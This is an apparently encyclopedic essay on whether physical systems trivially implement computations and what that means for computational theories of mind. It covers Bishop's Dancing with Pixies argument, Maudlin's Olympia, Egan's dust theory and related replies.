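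The rule isn't useful for small machines. The parity machine's table takes a few dozen bytes, which may be less than the constant c, so the rule gives much the same result for the light switch and the roll of paper. Functionalists may not mind, because they expect a mind to need a large machine, but a large machine can also have a short description. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. A few lines describe this machine even if the grid has a billion cells. The inequality then excludes almost nothing, because there is so little about the machine for the map to contain.

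Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Millhouse notes that changing the language lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant, but this constant can be as large as we like. In a language with a single symbol for the rock's map to M, the map has an extremely short description while M's remains long, so the rock appears to implement M very well. Nobody would choose such a language, but someone who thinks that having a mind is an objective matter needs a reason to reject it. One could require descriptions in terms of fundamental physical properties, as Lewis did for natural properties, but the rule would then rely on his ranking of properties.

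Apart from this choice, the rule involves no observers, purposes or meanings, but it makes implementation a matter of degree, which Millhouse accepts. He considers versions with a threshold for readers who object to a graded notion, but does not endorse them.

Description length can also be used to measure behaviour. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that counts a system's outputs only if they are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't much shorten the description of another. According to the paper, relabelling a wall's states creates no independent outputs, so a wall scores about zero. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that walls are intelligent, but it doesn't answer Putnam's second theorem, because two devices with the same outputs get the same count whatever happens inside them.

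### Work done by the map

A short map can still do all the computing. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagines using a waterfall to choose chess moves. This would require translating a chess position into a starting condition for the water, letting the water fall, and translating the result back into a move. Complexity theorists call such a translation a reduction. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reduction from chess to the waterfall would solve the chess problem itself, without using the waterfall in any essential way.

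*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates this as the conjecture that, for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well with similar resources and no waterfall. The claimed equivalence between waterfalls and chess programs therefore means little unless someone can demonstrate it with methods too weak to play chess on their own.

Suppose, for example, that the map for the parity machine may inspect only three places in a system. The light switch passes this test because the map can read its state from the lamp alone. A roll with twenty symbols fails because the map would have to inspect all twenty, since changing any one of them changes the parity. The rule about length would barely distinguish the two systems.

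Limiting the work alone is not enough, because one can do the work in advance and store the results. Compare two ways of reading the prime tester's verdict from a roll of paper, for numbers up to a trillion, with reading it from a machine that really does the division:

| How one reads the verdict | Length of the map | Work for each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Roll of paper: divide the recorded number | A few lines | Every division |
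| Roll of paper: look the number up in a list of primes | More than 37 billion entries | One look-up |
| Real prime tester: check its flag | A few lines | One look |

The two maps from the roll fail in different ways, so a good condition would limit both the length of a map and the work needed to apply it. It should still allow some work, because some computers store data in compressed form that has to be unpacked. The natural standard is that reading a state must take much less work than running the machine oneself, but "much less" is a matter of degree.

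Aaronson's claim about chess is a conjecture, and for most problems it is difficult to prove that no quicker method exists. A tank of water can also do useful computation in a reservoir computer. A philosophical objection is that if a rock were thinking, its thoughts would presumably not depend on how hard they were for us to read. But the condition can be understood without reference to an observer, because the number of steps in a translation is a mathematical fact that indicates how much of the computation takes place in the map and how much in the system.

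In *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation*, Konkoli (2015) starts from the physical system and asks which automaton it naturally implements. He writes for researchers who build computers from unusual materials. If every material implements every automaton, as Putnam's theorem implies, these researchers have no reason to test one material rather than another. Konkoli answers that the natural implementation is the one with the largest computing power and the lowest realisation cost, and he gives an algorithm for finding it.

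On this approach, the rock doesn't implement WordStar just because some map to WordStar is better than the others. What matters is which machine suits the rock best, and that may be a very uninteresting machine. However, computing power and low cost can conflict, so a definition that includes both needs a way to weigh them against each other. The result might also be wrong for minds. A brain's chemistry may offer far more computing power than the network of neurons that psychologists describe, and if the extra power outweighs the extra cost, the brain's natural computation would be a chemical one. Konkoli emphasizes the practical use of a system, so he can mention purposes. A functionalist who borrowed his definition would need a notion of cost that didn't depend on anybody's use.

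### Information and function

Anderson and Piccinini, in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), add physical constraints to the mapping and call the result the robust mapping account. The main constraint is physical-computational equivalence. As the physical states change, they must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map to.

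This constraint excludes the roll of paper, because the roll carries more information about the computation than the state it maps to. If we know only that the parity machine is in Odd, we can't tell which states it went through earlier, but if we also know that the roll reads 1101, we can tell that the machine went through Even, Odd, Even, Even and Odd. Input memories, clocks and the strings that triple all avoid conflicts by keeping a record, so the constraint removes the feature that makes them work.

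Applied strictly, this restriction might also exclude the light switch. A lamp that went off a second ago is warmer than one that has been off for an hour, so its physical condition carries information about its past that "Even" does not. We can avoid this by describing the lamp only as on or off, but then someone could describe the roll only as having an even or odd number of 1s, and it would carry exactly as much information as the parity machine's state. The result depends on which physical descriptions the account allows, which is again a question of which groupings are natural.

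According to the publisher's summary, Anderson and Piccinini argue that physical computation is determinate and that the nontrivial versions of pancomputationalism fail. They also argue that consciousness involves more than computation, so they are not defending computational sufficiency. Their definition of equivalence is exact, and it makes implementation a matter of degree only if one allows a tolerance for warm lamps. The definition also needs no observer, because how much information one physical variable carries about another doesn't depend on who is looking.

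Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account relies on purposes. On his 2015 definition, which Shagrir quotes in his *Review of Physical Computation*, a physical computing system is a mechanism whose teleological function is to perform a physical computation, and a physical computation is the manipulation of a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule. A teleological function is what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. The vehicle is whatever the mechanism manipulates, such as voltages, and it is medium-independent if the rule does not depend on what it is made of.

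A rock has no function, so it doesn't compute. Searle's wall may have one, but it is to hold up a ceiling. A stomach has the function of digesting food, but digestion needs particular chemicals, so its vehicle is not medium-independent. Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, also favours including mechanisms in an account of computation. But he notes that medium-independent properties exist at every scale and is unconvinced that they have a special role. A pattern of rising and falling, for instance, can occur in a temperature, a voltage or a price. Rocks are therefore excluded largely because they have no function.

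Whether the appeal to functions is circular depends on where functions come from. A laptop's function seems to come from its designers, and an account that relied on designers' intentions everywhere would presuppose minds. Biologists ascribe functions to hearts without mentioning intentions, so a theory of the brain can do the same. But if functions come from a history of natural selection, an exact copy of a brain that formed by chance would have no functions, so it would compute nothing and, according to computational functionalism, have no mind. One can avoid this by defining an organ's function as what it now contributes to the organism's survival, in which case the copy would compute once it began to keep a body alive.

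### Meaning as a condition

On the semantic view, which Shagrir defends in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a physical system computes only if its states represent something. This excludes rocks, hurricanes and stomachs, whose states have no meaning. The view is also meant to settle cases such as his electrical gate, which computes AND if its voltages are divided at one point and OR if they are divided at another. If the rest of the device uses the voltages above 2.5 to represent something, the gate computes OR in that device.

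*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from a similar case. A gate that computes AND when +5 volts counts as true and 0 volts as false computes OR if we reverse the assignment. It concludes that what any physical system computes depends on an observer's mapping, and that computational structure can't be the basis of consciousness. But this example is weaker than Shagrir's. Exchanging "true" and "false" throughout turns the table for AND into the table for OR, so to a functionalist, who cares only about the pattern, they are the same computation under two names. The same exchange turns Shagrir's AND into his OR, but his two dividing lines also group the voltages differently. For example, 3 volts and 6 volts count as different with the line at 5 volts and as the same with the line at 2.5. Because of this difference, a device built from such gates could implement two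 different automata at once.

One drawback of the semantic condition, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* points out, is that the brain doesn't compute if it has no representations. The condition also seems to reverse the order of explanation. Many cognitive scientists hoped to explain how thoughts can be about things partly by describing the brain's computations, but on the semantic view the brain's states need to be about things before it computes at all.

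Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes the usual way of avoiding this circle. Philosophers look for a relation that gives a mental state its content and can be specified without mentioning meaning or intention. Candidates include causal relations that carry information, and functions that evolved by natural selection. If one of these succeeds, meaning no longer presupposes a mind.

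The roll of paper is a problem for the informational version. The device is in the state that maps to Odd exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd, so that state carries perfect information about parity. If carrying information were enough for meaning, the roll would represent parity and count as implementing the parity machine. A stricter version could exclude the roll by requiring another part of the system to use the state as a sign of parity, since nothing in the device reads the roll. But this version would need an account of use, which probably requires an account of function.

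This condition also changes the thesis of computational sufficiency. Chalmers thought the right causal pattern was enough for a mind, whatever its parts represented. On the semantic view, two systems with the same causal pattern might perform different computations because their states represent different things.

### Leaving implementation unanalysed

All the proposals so far try to define implementation in other terms. Rescorla does not, because he thinks most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause, person and knowledge, resist non-circular definition. He treats implementation as primitive and tries to clarify it without reducing it to anything else. According to his theory, descriptivism, a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The system must be able to be in the states the model specifies and must reliably change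 among them as the model's instructions require.

Rescorla imagines an architect who orders a lift that implements the four-state elevator controller. The engineer delivers a box that never moves. It has the four buttons and a working door, but a red light that switches on and off takes the place of the first and second floors. The engineer explains that the causal structure of his machine mirrors the formal structure of the model, and the architect fires him. Rescorla concludes that because the model describes travelling between floors, a matching causal pattern is necessary but not sufficient to implement it.

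Rescorla also holds that a model has conditions of implementation only because people use it in certain ways. A machine's table is a mathematical object, and nothing in it determines whether the entry for a state names the next state or the one after that in a list. He compares this to following a recipe. The words "add salt" mean what they do because of how people use them, but whether a cook has added salt doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. His view therefore differs from Searle's view that computation is relative to an observer, though it resembles it. Where practice leaves a condition open, as when a program's "memory location" could be either physical or virtual, people can settle it by stipulation.

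This makes implementation objective and not a matter of degree, since a model either describes a system accurately or doesn't. It also depends on the mind for little beyond the ordinary use of language. But functionalists, who define mental states by their place in a causal pattern, still need to restrict the mapping. Unless they know which mappings count, "the model accurately describes the brain" is no clearer than "the brain implements the model".

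*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) also adds detail to the computational side of the mapping. It describes earlier replies to Putnam as limiting the physical states that a mapping may use, and proposes instead to treat a computer architecture as a kind of blueprint with physical features, such as a Turing machine's head that moves along a tape. On this account, a system implements an architecture to the extent that the two resemble each other. The degree of resemblance is the number of relevant features they share, minus the number the system lacks, minus the number of extra features it has. If a blueprint specifies six features and a rock has one of them and no extra ones, the rock scores 1 − 5 − 0 = −4, while a perfect match scores 6.

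*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) treats implementation as a matter of degree, noting that computer scientists often call one device a better implementation than another. It says only that implementation requires a "sufficiently high" score, which it acknowledges is a placeholder. The more serious problem for functionalists is that a blueprint can specify what a machine is made of, as in the paper's example of a processor design that tacitly requires a silicon wafer. If the blueprint of a mind required neurons in the same way, no computer could match it fully, and whether the same mind could run on different hardware would depend on what one wrote into the blueprint.

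Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, keeps implementation relative to human practice. On his account, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, a particular way of regarding the system computationally, and there can be non-arbitrary grounds for preferring one scheme. He sees little reason to think computation is trivial relative to a given scheme. This may be all that computer science needs, but a theory on which a mind exists because of a computation must also explain what makes one scheme the right one when nobody is applying any.

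### Sprevak's pluralism

Sprevak surveyed the triviality arguments of Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and Chalmers in 2018. He thinks they differ in strength and scope but together rule out the classical mapping theory, according to which a physical system implements a computation if the two share a structure. More sophisticated theories can defeat the arguments, but always with some drawback. He therefore welcomes the arguments as a way to measure each theory's drawbacks.

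To limit these drawbacks, he tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation, giving up the search for a single account that fits every case. An engineer testing a chip might use a condition that mentions the chip's purpose, while a neuroscientist might need one that mentions representation and a physicist one that mentions neither. Each could then avoid the drawbacks that matter most for their own work.

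Pluralism about implementation conditions suits explanation better than it suits computational functionalism. If a device implements the computation that is supposed to be enough for pain under one condition but not under another, an engineer can use whichever condition is more useful. But whether the device is in pain can't depend on that choice, so a functionalist still has to say which condition determines who has a mind.

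## Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument

Several of the conditions that keep a rock from implementing a mind concern what the rock would do in circumstances that never arise. The computer scientist Mark Bishop argues that such conditions can't matter to conscious experience, by which he means pains, smells and the look of a red rose. He presented the argument in *Dancing with Pixies* in 2002 and has defended it in later papers.

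Bishop aimed the argument at people who hoped to build conscious machines. As an example, Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, cites a British research council's award of about £500,000 to a team at Essex and Bristol universities. The team hoped to produce consciousness in a humanoid robot called Cronos by giving its computer the right internal models. The roboticist Kevin Warwick had already claimed that some robots were as conscious as slugs.

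### The steps of the reductio

Bishop begins by supposing that a robot has a series of experiences between being switched on and being switched off.

1. The robot has these experiences because its computer runs program P on input I.
2. The experiences depend only on the sequence of computational states that the computer goes through in that time.
3. Once the input is fixed, this sequence is a single line with no branches.
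4. Some mapping pairs this line, step by step, with the successive states of any open physical system.
5. So every open physical system has the robot's experiences.
6. This is absurd, so running P on I is not what gives the robot its experiences.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) supports step 2 by appealing to multiple realizability. If the experiences come from the computer and not from anything outside it, and if the same program would produce them on the latest Intel processor or on a machine made of toilet rolls, then the hardware makes no difference. Both machines go through the same series of computational states.

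For step 3 he borrows a machine from Turing. A wheel with three positions, q₁, q₂ and q₃, turns to the next position every second unless a brake holds it still, and a lamp lights at q₃. Without knowing what the brake will do, we can't say whether a wheel at q₁ will stay there or move to q₂. But if the brake will be off, off, on and off, a wheel that starts at q₁ must go through q₁, q₂, q₃, q₃, q₁. The same is true of a robot's computer. Because its memory is finite, we can treat the contents of the memory and the state of the processor together as one large state, and each such state has one successor once we know the input. A loop that runs three times is just the same few states written out three times.

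Step 4 applies Putnam's mapping to Bishop's counter, which could be a car's milometer. If the counter goes through c₁ to c₅ while the wheel makes its four moves, we map "c₁ or c₅" to q₁, c₂ to q₂, and "c₃ or c₄" to q₃. A cup of cooling tea would also work, because its total state never repeats. So if the robot is happy, the tea is happy too. Bishop (2004) writes in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* that at this point "little pixies are dancing everywhere".

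Bishop rejects this outcome because he thinks panpsychism is implausible, given what we know about the physical world and our wish to explain everything in physical terms.

### Why Bishop needs only a trace

As Chalmers showed, an arbitrary object can implement an automaton with inputs only if it has a different state for each possible input history. If a robot receives one of two inputs at each of a hundred steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories. Bishop's counter needs only about a hundred states, because it has to match only the history that occurs.

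The counter matches only the robot's trace, and, as O'Rourke pointed out about Putnam's rock, a trace is not an automaton. Bishop grants this but says he doesn't need the automaton. He is asking what gives rise to an experience the robot has between two particular times, and during that time the robot goes through only one trace.

Two objections to this move came before Chalmers's. One was from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said of a similar device in Searle's work that "this is not science", because one can draw up the mapping only after learning the input. Bishop replies by asking us to run the robot twice from the same starting state, recording the input of the first run and using it again for the second. The robot is deterministic, so it goes through the same states both times and presumably has the same experiences, even though we knew the whole input before the second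 run. This is a good answer to the worry about when we learn the input.

Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist at Keele University, objected that an automaton recognises the strings of a language only if it would also give the right answers for strings other than the one it was given. Bishop agrees about recognition but denies that what a creature feels now depends on what it could feel in other circumstances. He thinks somebody who could never feel pleasure would still feel something when hurt. But functionalists define pain partly by what it would lead to in various circumstances, so Bishop needs an argument that they are wrong.

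### Removing the branches

Bishop adapts Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If silicon could not support experience, the person's experience would have to fade or vanish during the replacement, while they kept insisting that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that the material makes no difference to experience.

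Bishop starts with a robot, R₁, whose program copies the functional organisation of a conscious being in fine detail. R₁ has a red square in front of its camera and repeatedly reports the colour. Bishop contrasts R₁ with R₂, which gets the same states from an open physical system through Putnam's mapping. According to Chalmers, R₁ may be conscious and R₂ is not, because R₂ would not respond correctly if the input changed.

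R₁'s program contains many instructions of the form "if the input is greater than 0, go from A to B; otherwise go from A to C". Suppose the input from the red square is always 1. The robot then never goes from A to C, so we can replace the instruction with "go from A to B" without changing the robot's behavior. We repeat this at every branch until the program is a list of states with no alternatives.

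If R₁ sees bright red and the last robot sees nothing, then the red must either fade through pink to nothing or vanish suddenly at one of the replacements. In both cases, something the robot never does on this input affects what it experiences. Conversely, adding nonsense code that the robot can never reach could brighten or dim its red. Bishop finds this incredible, and concludes that all the robots have the same experience and that counterfactuals cannot affect it.

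Chalmers replied that each chip in his thought experiment preserves the brain's functional organisation, whereas each deletion in Bishop's destroys some of the robot's, until the robot "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Functionalists expect changes in organisation to matter, so they have no reason to be surprised if the robot's experience disappears.

In answer, Bishop imagines that the link between R₁'s camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the current image, breaks, so that the frame store always contains a red square. R₁ now reports red whatever is in front of it, so it too is insensitive to its input. But its program and the numbers the program reads haven't changed, so its experience should be the same as before, like a person's hallucination of red. Bishop concludes that insensitivity to input can't by itself affect experience.

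This shows less than Bishop claims. The damaged robot is insensitive to the world, but its program is still sensitive to the frame store. If the store held a green square, the robot would report green. We can draw the boundary of the system further in, as with Chalmers's paralysed person. The other robot, which has lost all its branches, would report red even if somebody put green into its frame store.

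### Deleting a test

At a conference in Tucson in 2006, Chrisley raised a different objection, that the deletion changes what physically happens inside the robot during the run, and not only what would have happened under other conditions. Before the deletion, the robot's computer carried out a test at each branch and acted on the result, but afterwards it carries out no test.

Bishop replies that a test with a fixed result can't contribute to experience. Many compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine, remove such tests. They replace "if 11 is greater than 10" with a simple jump, and do the same with "if A is greater than 10" when they can determine that A will never be 10 or less. If carrying out the test mattered to experience, what a robot felt would depend on which compiler its makers had used.

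To apply this to the red square, he describes four robots that run the same program, which reads a number from a memory location and branches on whether it is 0. Robot A has a working colour sensor. A red light shines permanently on robot B's sensor, robot C's sensor is stuck on red, and robot D's circuitry always writes the number for red into memory, whatever its sensor registers. The program does the same things with the same number in all four robots, so Bishop thinks they all see red if any does. Since an optimising compiler could remove the test for 0 from robot D's program, he infers that the test was never needed.

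A compiler makes only replacements that are safe for every input the program could receive. It would keep the test in robot A's program because the sensor might register a different input. Bishop's deletions are safe for only one input, so they damage the program more than a compiler's replacements do.

It is also not absurd for experience to depend on the compiler. A compiler only has to preserve a program's outputs, so a thorough one could detect that the calculation in the prime tester that always outputs zero never affects the output, and delete all of it. Anyone who believes that calculation can be a kind of thinking even when it doesn't affect the output is therefore already committed to the view that a compiler could remove some thinking.

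We can meet Chrisley's objection without discussing compilers. We could leave every test in place and erase only the instructions the robot would have followed if a test had come out differently. The computer would then go through exactly the same steps as before. The philosopher Tim Maudlin built an argument on this idea more than a decade before Bishop's papers.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) begins with what he calls the supervenience thesis, according to which two physical systems with exactly the same physical activity during some period have the same conscious experience, if any, during that period. On this view, an object that never interacts with a system can't affect whether the system has a toothache.

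He then imagines a clockwork Turing machine called Klara, which runs a program that is supposed to be enough for some experience, say a toothache. Her tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin takes one particular run and rearranges the troughs into the order in which she visits them. If she returns to a trough, he puts another one at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

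A second machine, Olympia, can make the same changes to the troughs with hardly any mechanism. Its arm moves from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others regardless of what they contain. Olympia therefore computes nothing of interest, and no computationalist would say that it has a toothache.

To give Olympia the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin attaches a float to every trough and connects each float by a chain to a copy of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If a trough has the wrong contents when the arm arrives, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia now does what the program requires for every possible tape, so she implements it and, by the thesis of computational sufficiency, has a toothache.

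On the original tape, however, no float moves and no chain tightens. Only the arm moves, along with the latches that release the floats as it passes. So Olympia has a toothache only when the idle copies are connected, although the physical activity is the same either way, which contradicts the supervenience thesis. Maudlin concludes that a computationalist must give up the thesis, give up the claim that running the program is enough for the experience, or accept that a trivial computation can be conscious.

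Two variations make the difference between the cases as small as possible. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of every copy of Klara, so that each copy would jam if it started. The metal touches nothing, but Olympia no longer supports the right counterfactuals, so her toothache should stop. In the other, the chains slowly rust from run to run. At some point they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and from that run on there should be no toothache, even though the arm moves as before.

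Bishop adopts the supervenience thesis from Maudlin, and both deny that idle machinery can affect experience. But Maudlin says nothing about minds in rocks, and he rules out the kind of mapping Bishop uses, since a rock sitting on a table does not change its machine state at 12:01 just because we have given each minute a different label. Stricter limits on mappings therefore threaten Bishop's argument but not Maudlin's.

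### Which step can go

Step 3 is hard to dispute for a deterministic machine, and the simple mapping account guarantees step 4, so the argument's success depends mainly on step 2. That step combines the claim that only the states the robot goes through matter with the claim that it doesn't matter how those states are physically realised.

The branch-removal argument supports the first of these claims. A critic could reply that experience depends on dispositions as well as activity. Functionalists have always said this about beliefs, and Maudlin grants that it is plausible for intelligence, which is an ability. He thinks it is much less plausible for a toothache, which is fully present while it lasts. He asks us to imagine recording a brain twice, with every neuron firing in exactly the same way both times. Between the recordings, somebody cuts a connection that played no part in either. According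 to the computationalist, the person might have been conscious the first time but not the second.

A functionalist can soften this by saying that one lost connection makes only a tiny difference to experience. That won't help if we cut every connection that played no part in the neurons' firing. The functionalist must then say that the person felt nothing or much less, although every neuron fired as before. Some will accept this, because a brain in that condition could no longer respond to anything new, but others will find it as incredible as Bishop does.

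Another answer is that counterfactuals are part of what happens. When we say that the red square caused the robot's report, we imply that, other things being equal, the robot would not have made that report without the square. Deleting counterfactuals can therefore delete causes, but it doesn't always. In Maudlin's example, a ball runs down a pinball table, and removing pins that it never touches leaves it on the same path for the same reasons. Those pins were not among the causes, although they affected where other balls would have gone. The copies of Klara are like the untouched pins, but Bishop deletes the tests by which the input led to the report, so the red square no longer causes the robot to say "red". A functionalist who cares only about the causes at work in the actual run can therefore reject Bishop's argument without claiming that idle machinery matters. Maudlin's own view is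 similar. He thinks that running a program may still be necessary for having a mind, but that the physical activity itself has to support the program's counterfactuals.

The robots do not support the other half of step 2, even if all of them see red, including the last one, which has no branches. That robot still has a processor that moves from each state to the next by reading its memory. To extend the conclusion from this robot to the tea, we need a mapping that groups together states of the tea that have nothing in common. Bishop defends such mappings by pointing out that every computer needs a mapping. In one common type of circuit, 0 volts means "false" and 5 volts means "true", whereas on some cables −15 to −3 volts means "true" and 3 to 15 volts means "false". Like Searle, he concludes that computational states are never intrinsic to matter.

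But needing some mapping does not make every mapping acceptable. The rule about cables takes one line to state, whereas the mapping from the tea, like the rock's map to a large machine, has to contain the whole run. Bishop could reply that the length of a description seems irrelevant to whether something hurts. Even so, removing branches gives no reason to think that the tea and the robot are alike in the respects that do matter.

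A believer in computational minds can also accept step 5 and keep the supposition in step 1, as defenders of dust theory do.

### Language models and later discussion

Bishop has since applied the argument beyond robots. In *Consciousness and Creativity*, he combines it with Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a computer program can't be creative in the full sense, because it feels and understands nothing of what it produces. On this view, any creativity the program seems to have belongs to the people who made it.

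The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that deep neural networks only find associations in data and that machines need models of cause and effect to reach human-level intelligence. Bishop (2021) argues that adding such models would not give a machine understanding. He presents three arguments that computation alone can never produce understanding: the Chinese Room, Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Dancing with Pixies. The third argument does not depend on what the program does, so it applies equally to systems with and without causal models. In a later review, Bishop (2023) repeats that any computational account of conscious experience entails a "vacuous form of panpsychism".

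Large language models fit steps 1 to 4 easily. If we fix the text that a model receives and the random numbers it uses to choose its words, its reply is a single line of states. Branch removal is harder to apply to them. Most of these models carry out nearly the same multiplications for any text, with only the numbers changing, so their programs contain few unused branches. To make such a model insensitive to its input, we would have to replace the results of its multiplications with stored values, which alters machinery in use throughout the run. Chrisley's objection then applies at nearly every step.

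Philosophers also still debate the argument that Bishop adapted. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) challenges Chalmers's reasoning about replacing neurons, which Chalmers used to argue that, given the laws of nature, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experience. Bishop reaches a very different conclusion, but he too infers from a series of small changes that experience must be the same at both ends. If experience could fade over such a series, his step from R₁ to R₂ would fail too.

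## Dust theory: a mind in every interpretation of matter

Bishop thought it absurd that every open physical system should have a robot's experiences. Other writers have reasoned similarly and accepted the conclusion. The best-known version is dust theory, from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994). According to this theory, a mind exists if there is any way to read some collection of events as its successive states. These events, the "dust", may be centuries and light years apart and have no effect on one another.

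Dust theory goes further than Putnam's theorem. Putnam's rock is a single object that passes through its states in the order the automaton requires. Dust theory drops both conditions, so an interpreter need only match each state to some event, wherever and whenever it occurs.

### Counting to ten

EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan* explains that the novel is about Copies, digital simulations of individual people, and that its characters dispute whether Copies are conscious. Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself, which counts aloud to ten while computers calculate its states in increasingly strange ways. The Copy never notices anything unusual. Each step from this experiment to dust theory drops something that the previous step kept.

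| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Slow running | Ten simulated seconds take much longer outside | A machine computes each state from the last, in order |
| Scattered running | Processors in different places share the work | Messages carry the results from one processor to another |
| Running out of order | The last state comes first | A machine still produces every state |
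| Dust | Nobody computes anything | Some reading of the events matches the states |

The first two steps are easy to accept. A slower machine also slows the Copy's simulated clock, so nothing inside the simulation detects the slowdown, and computers in different cities often share a calculation. The third step is harder to accept. *Dust*, a web page by a sceptical reader of the novel, objects that if the Copy's state at the end of the ten seconds contains memories of counting, the machine must compute the counting first.

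Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers' questions (2007, revised 2009), that such a leap would almost certainly be impossible. He says he ignored the problem to keep the story simple, and suggests a version that could work. The computer would first calculate the intermediate states in some obscure code, then produce them in the ordinary code in reverse order. The Hashlife algorithm can sometimes skip many steps of the Game of Life, but Egan doubts that anything similar would work efficiently for a human body.

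His repair weakens the experiment. If the code makes no difference to the Copy, then the Copy lived through the ten seconds in the right order during the first calculation. The backward run may be only a replay that produces no new experience, and the Copy would remember counting either way. Egan accepts that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's initial state determines what it will report.

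Even if the order of computing makes no difference, the computing itself might. In the backward run, a machine generates every state and stores it using the same code throughout, whereas in the dust nothing generates the states and the code may change from one event to the next.

Durham nevertheless trusts the theory enough to start a simulated universe, switch it off, and expect it to continue in the dust. He starts it in a "Garden of Eden" configuration, a state that could not arise from any earlier state under the simulation's rules. He reasons that if he can trace his history back to such a state, that history is the only past the dust could give him. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines this reasoning. A cellular automaton has Garden of Eden states only if it also has different states that lead to the same successor.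 Durham could therefore find himself in a state with two possible pasts, and the dust would contain both.

### A brain divided among billions of baths

More than a decade before the novel, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined a similar series of steps carried out on a living brain. In his *The Story of a Brain* (1981), disease destroys a young man's body, and scientists keep his brain in a bath of nutrients. They make his neurons fire exactly as they would if he were having pleasant experiences. Then a drunken watchman splits the brain in two.

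The scientists want to connect the halves, but signals sent by wire or radio would arrive slightly late. So they give each half a device that delivers, on a prepared schedule, the impulses that the other half would have sent. They move the halves to separate laboratories and then see no reason to run them on the same day. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and its own keeper, and billions of people help give the man his experiences. By then the keepers have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without asking why order should matter.

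At each stage a worried colleague called Cassander asks whether the scientists have removed something essential, and they reply by asking how the neurons could know the difference. Eventually a keeper called Spoilar applies this reply consistently. He reasons that neurons of the same type are interchangeable and that a neuron can't know when the others fire, so a single firing of one neuron of each type would be enough for every possible experience. Such firings are always happening in the keepers' own heads. Spoilar then realises that his own experiences may be only scattered firings of this kind, in which case he has no reason to believe in the brains and neurons that led him to the theory.

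Zuboff's story is a good reason to distrust the question about what neurons could know. A neuron in an ordinary head doesn't know that the other neurons exist, so by this test nothing beyond a single neuron could ever matter to experience. The important change comes when the scientists replace the wires with recordings, because one half of the brain then no longer affects the other. A functionalist can say that the experience survives the wires but not the recordings. This implies that the experience can end even though each half fires exactly as before and the brain, if the scientists connected its parts to a mouth, would still report that the man was having fun.

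### Playbooks and meteor showers

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a conclusion like Egan's by considering what it means to interpret a simulation. A weather simulation is a series of numbers that another program turns into pictures of clouds. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), Moravec points out that a very large lookup table could do this by pairing each state of the simulation with a picture. But some table also pairs the ticks of a clock with the history of any world we like. He concludes that a clock simulates a complex world if we read it with the right "playbook".

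Somebody could read the playbook just as well without the clock. Moravec infers from this that physical machinery was never what made a simulated world exist, though one might instead infer that the clock was never simulating anything. He adopts a form of Platonism, on which every possible world exists as a mathematical object, as numbers do for Plato. Minds then exist without any clock or dust, and robots, books and brains are ways of looking at them. With the right playbook, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a self-aware mind, although we will probably never find that reading among all the others.

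Moravec's *Existence as Ascription* (1999) restates the argument from two premises. The first is that minds in properly designed computers can have conscious experiences, and the second is that experiences of virtual worlds can be as vivid as experiences of the physical one. Many people who would never attribute a mind to a clock accept both. To conclude that a clock has a mind, Moravec must also assume that every mathematically possible interpretation counts. In the 1998 essay he defends this assumption by noting that there is no obvious point at which an interpretation becomes too complicated, and that a foreign language sounds like gibberish until one learns it. But a dictionary and a grammar also work for sentences that nobody has yet spoken, whereas the playbook used to interpret the clock needs a new entry for every tick.

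In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* (1995), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier uses the same idea against people who think they would survive as software, whom he jokingly calls zombies. He asks them to record the paths of a meteor shower as a string of numbers. A program is also a string of numbers, and what it does depends on the computer that runs it. With enough searching, one could find a computer that runs the meteor data as the program of somebody's brain. More data and a stranger computer would add the person's surroundings, and eventually a whole lifetime.

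A defender of computational minds might object that the shower counts as a program only once the computer exists. Lanier responds by looking for a computer, Ralph, that interprets the shower as a world containing an emulation of Ralph, called Fred. Fred interprets the shower just as Ralph does, and turning Ralph off leaves the shower unchanged. Lanier concludes that computers exist only for people who recognise them as computers. He thinks that if computation gave rise to consciousness, an "infinite cloud of slightly different consciousnesses" would surround each person, which would severely violate Occam's razor.

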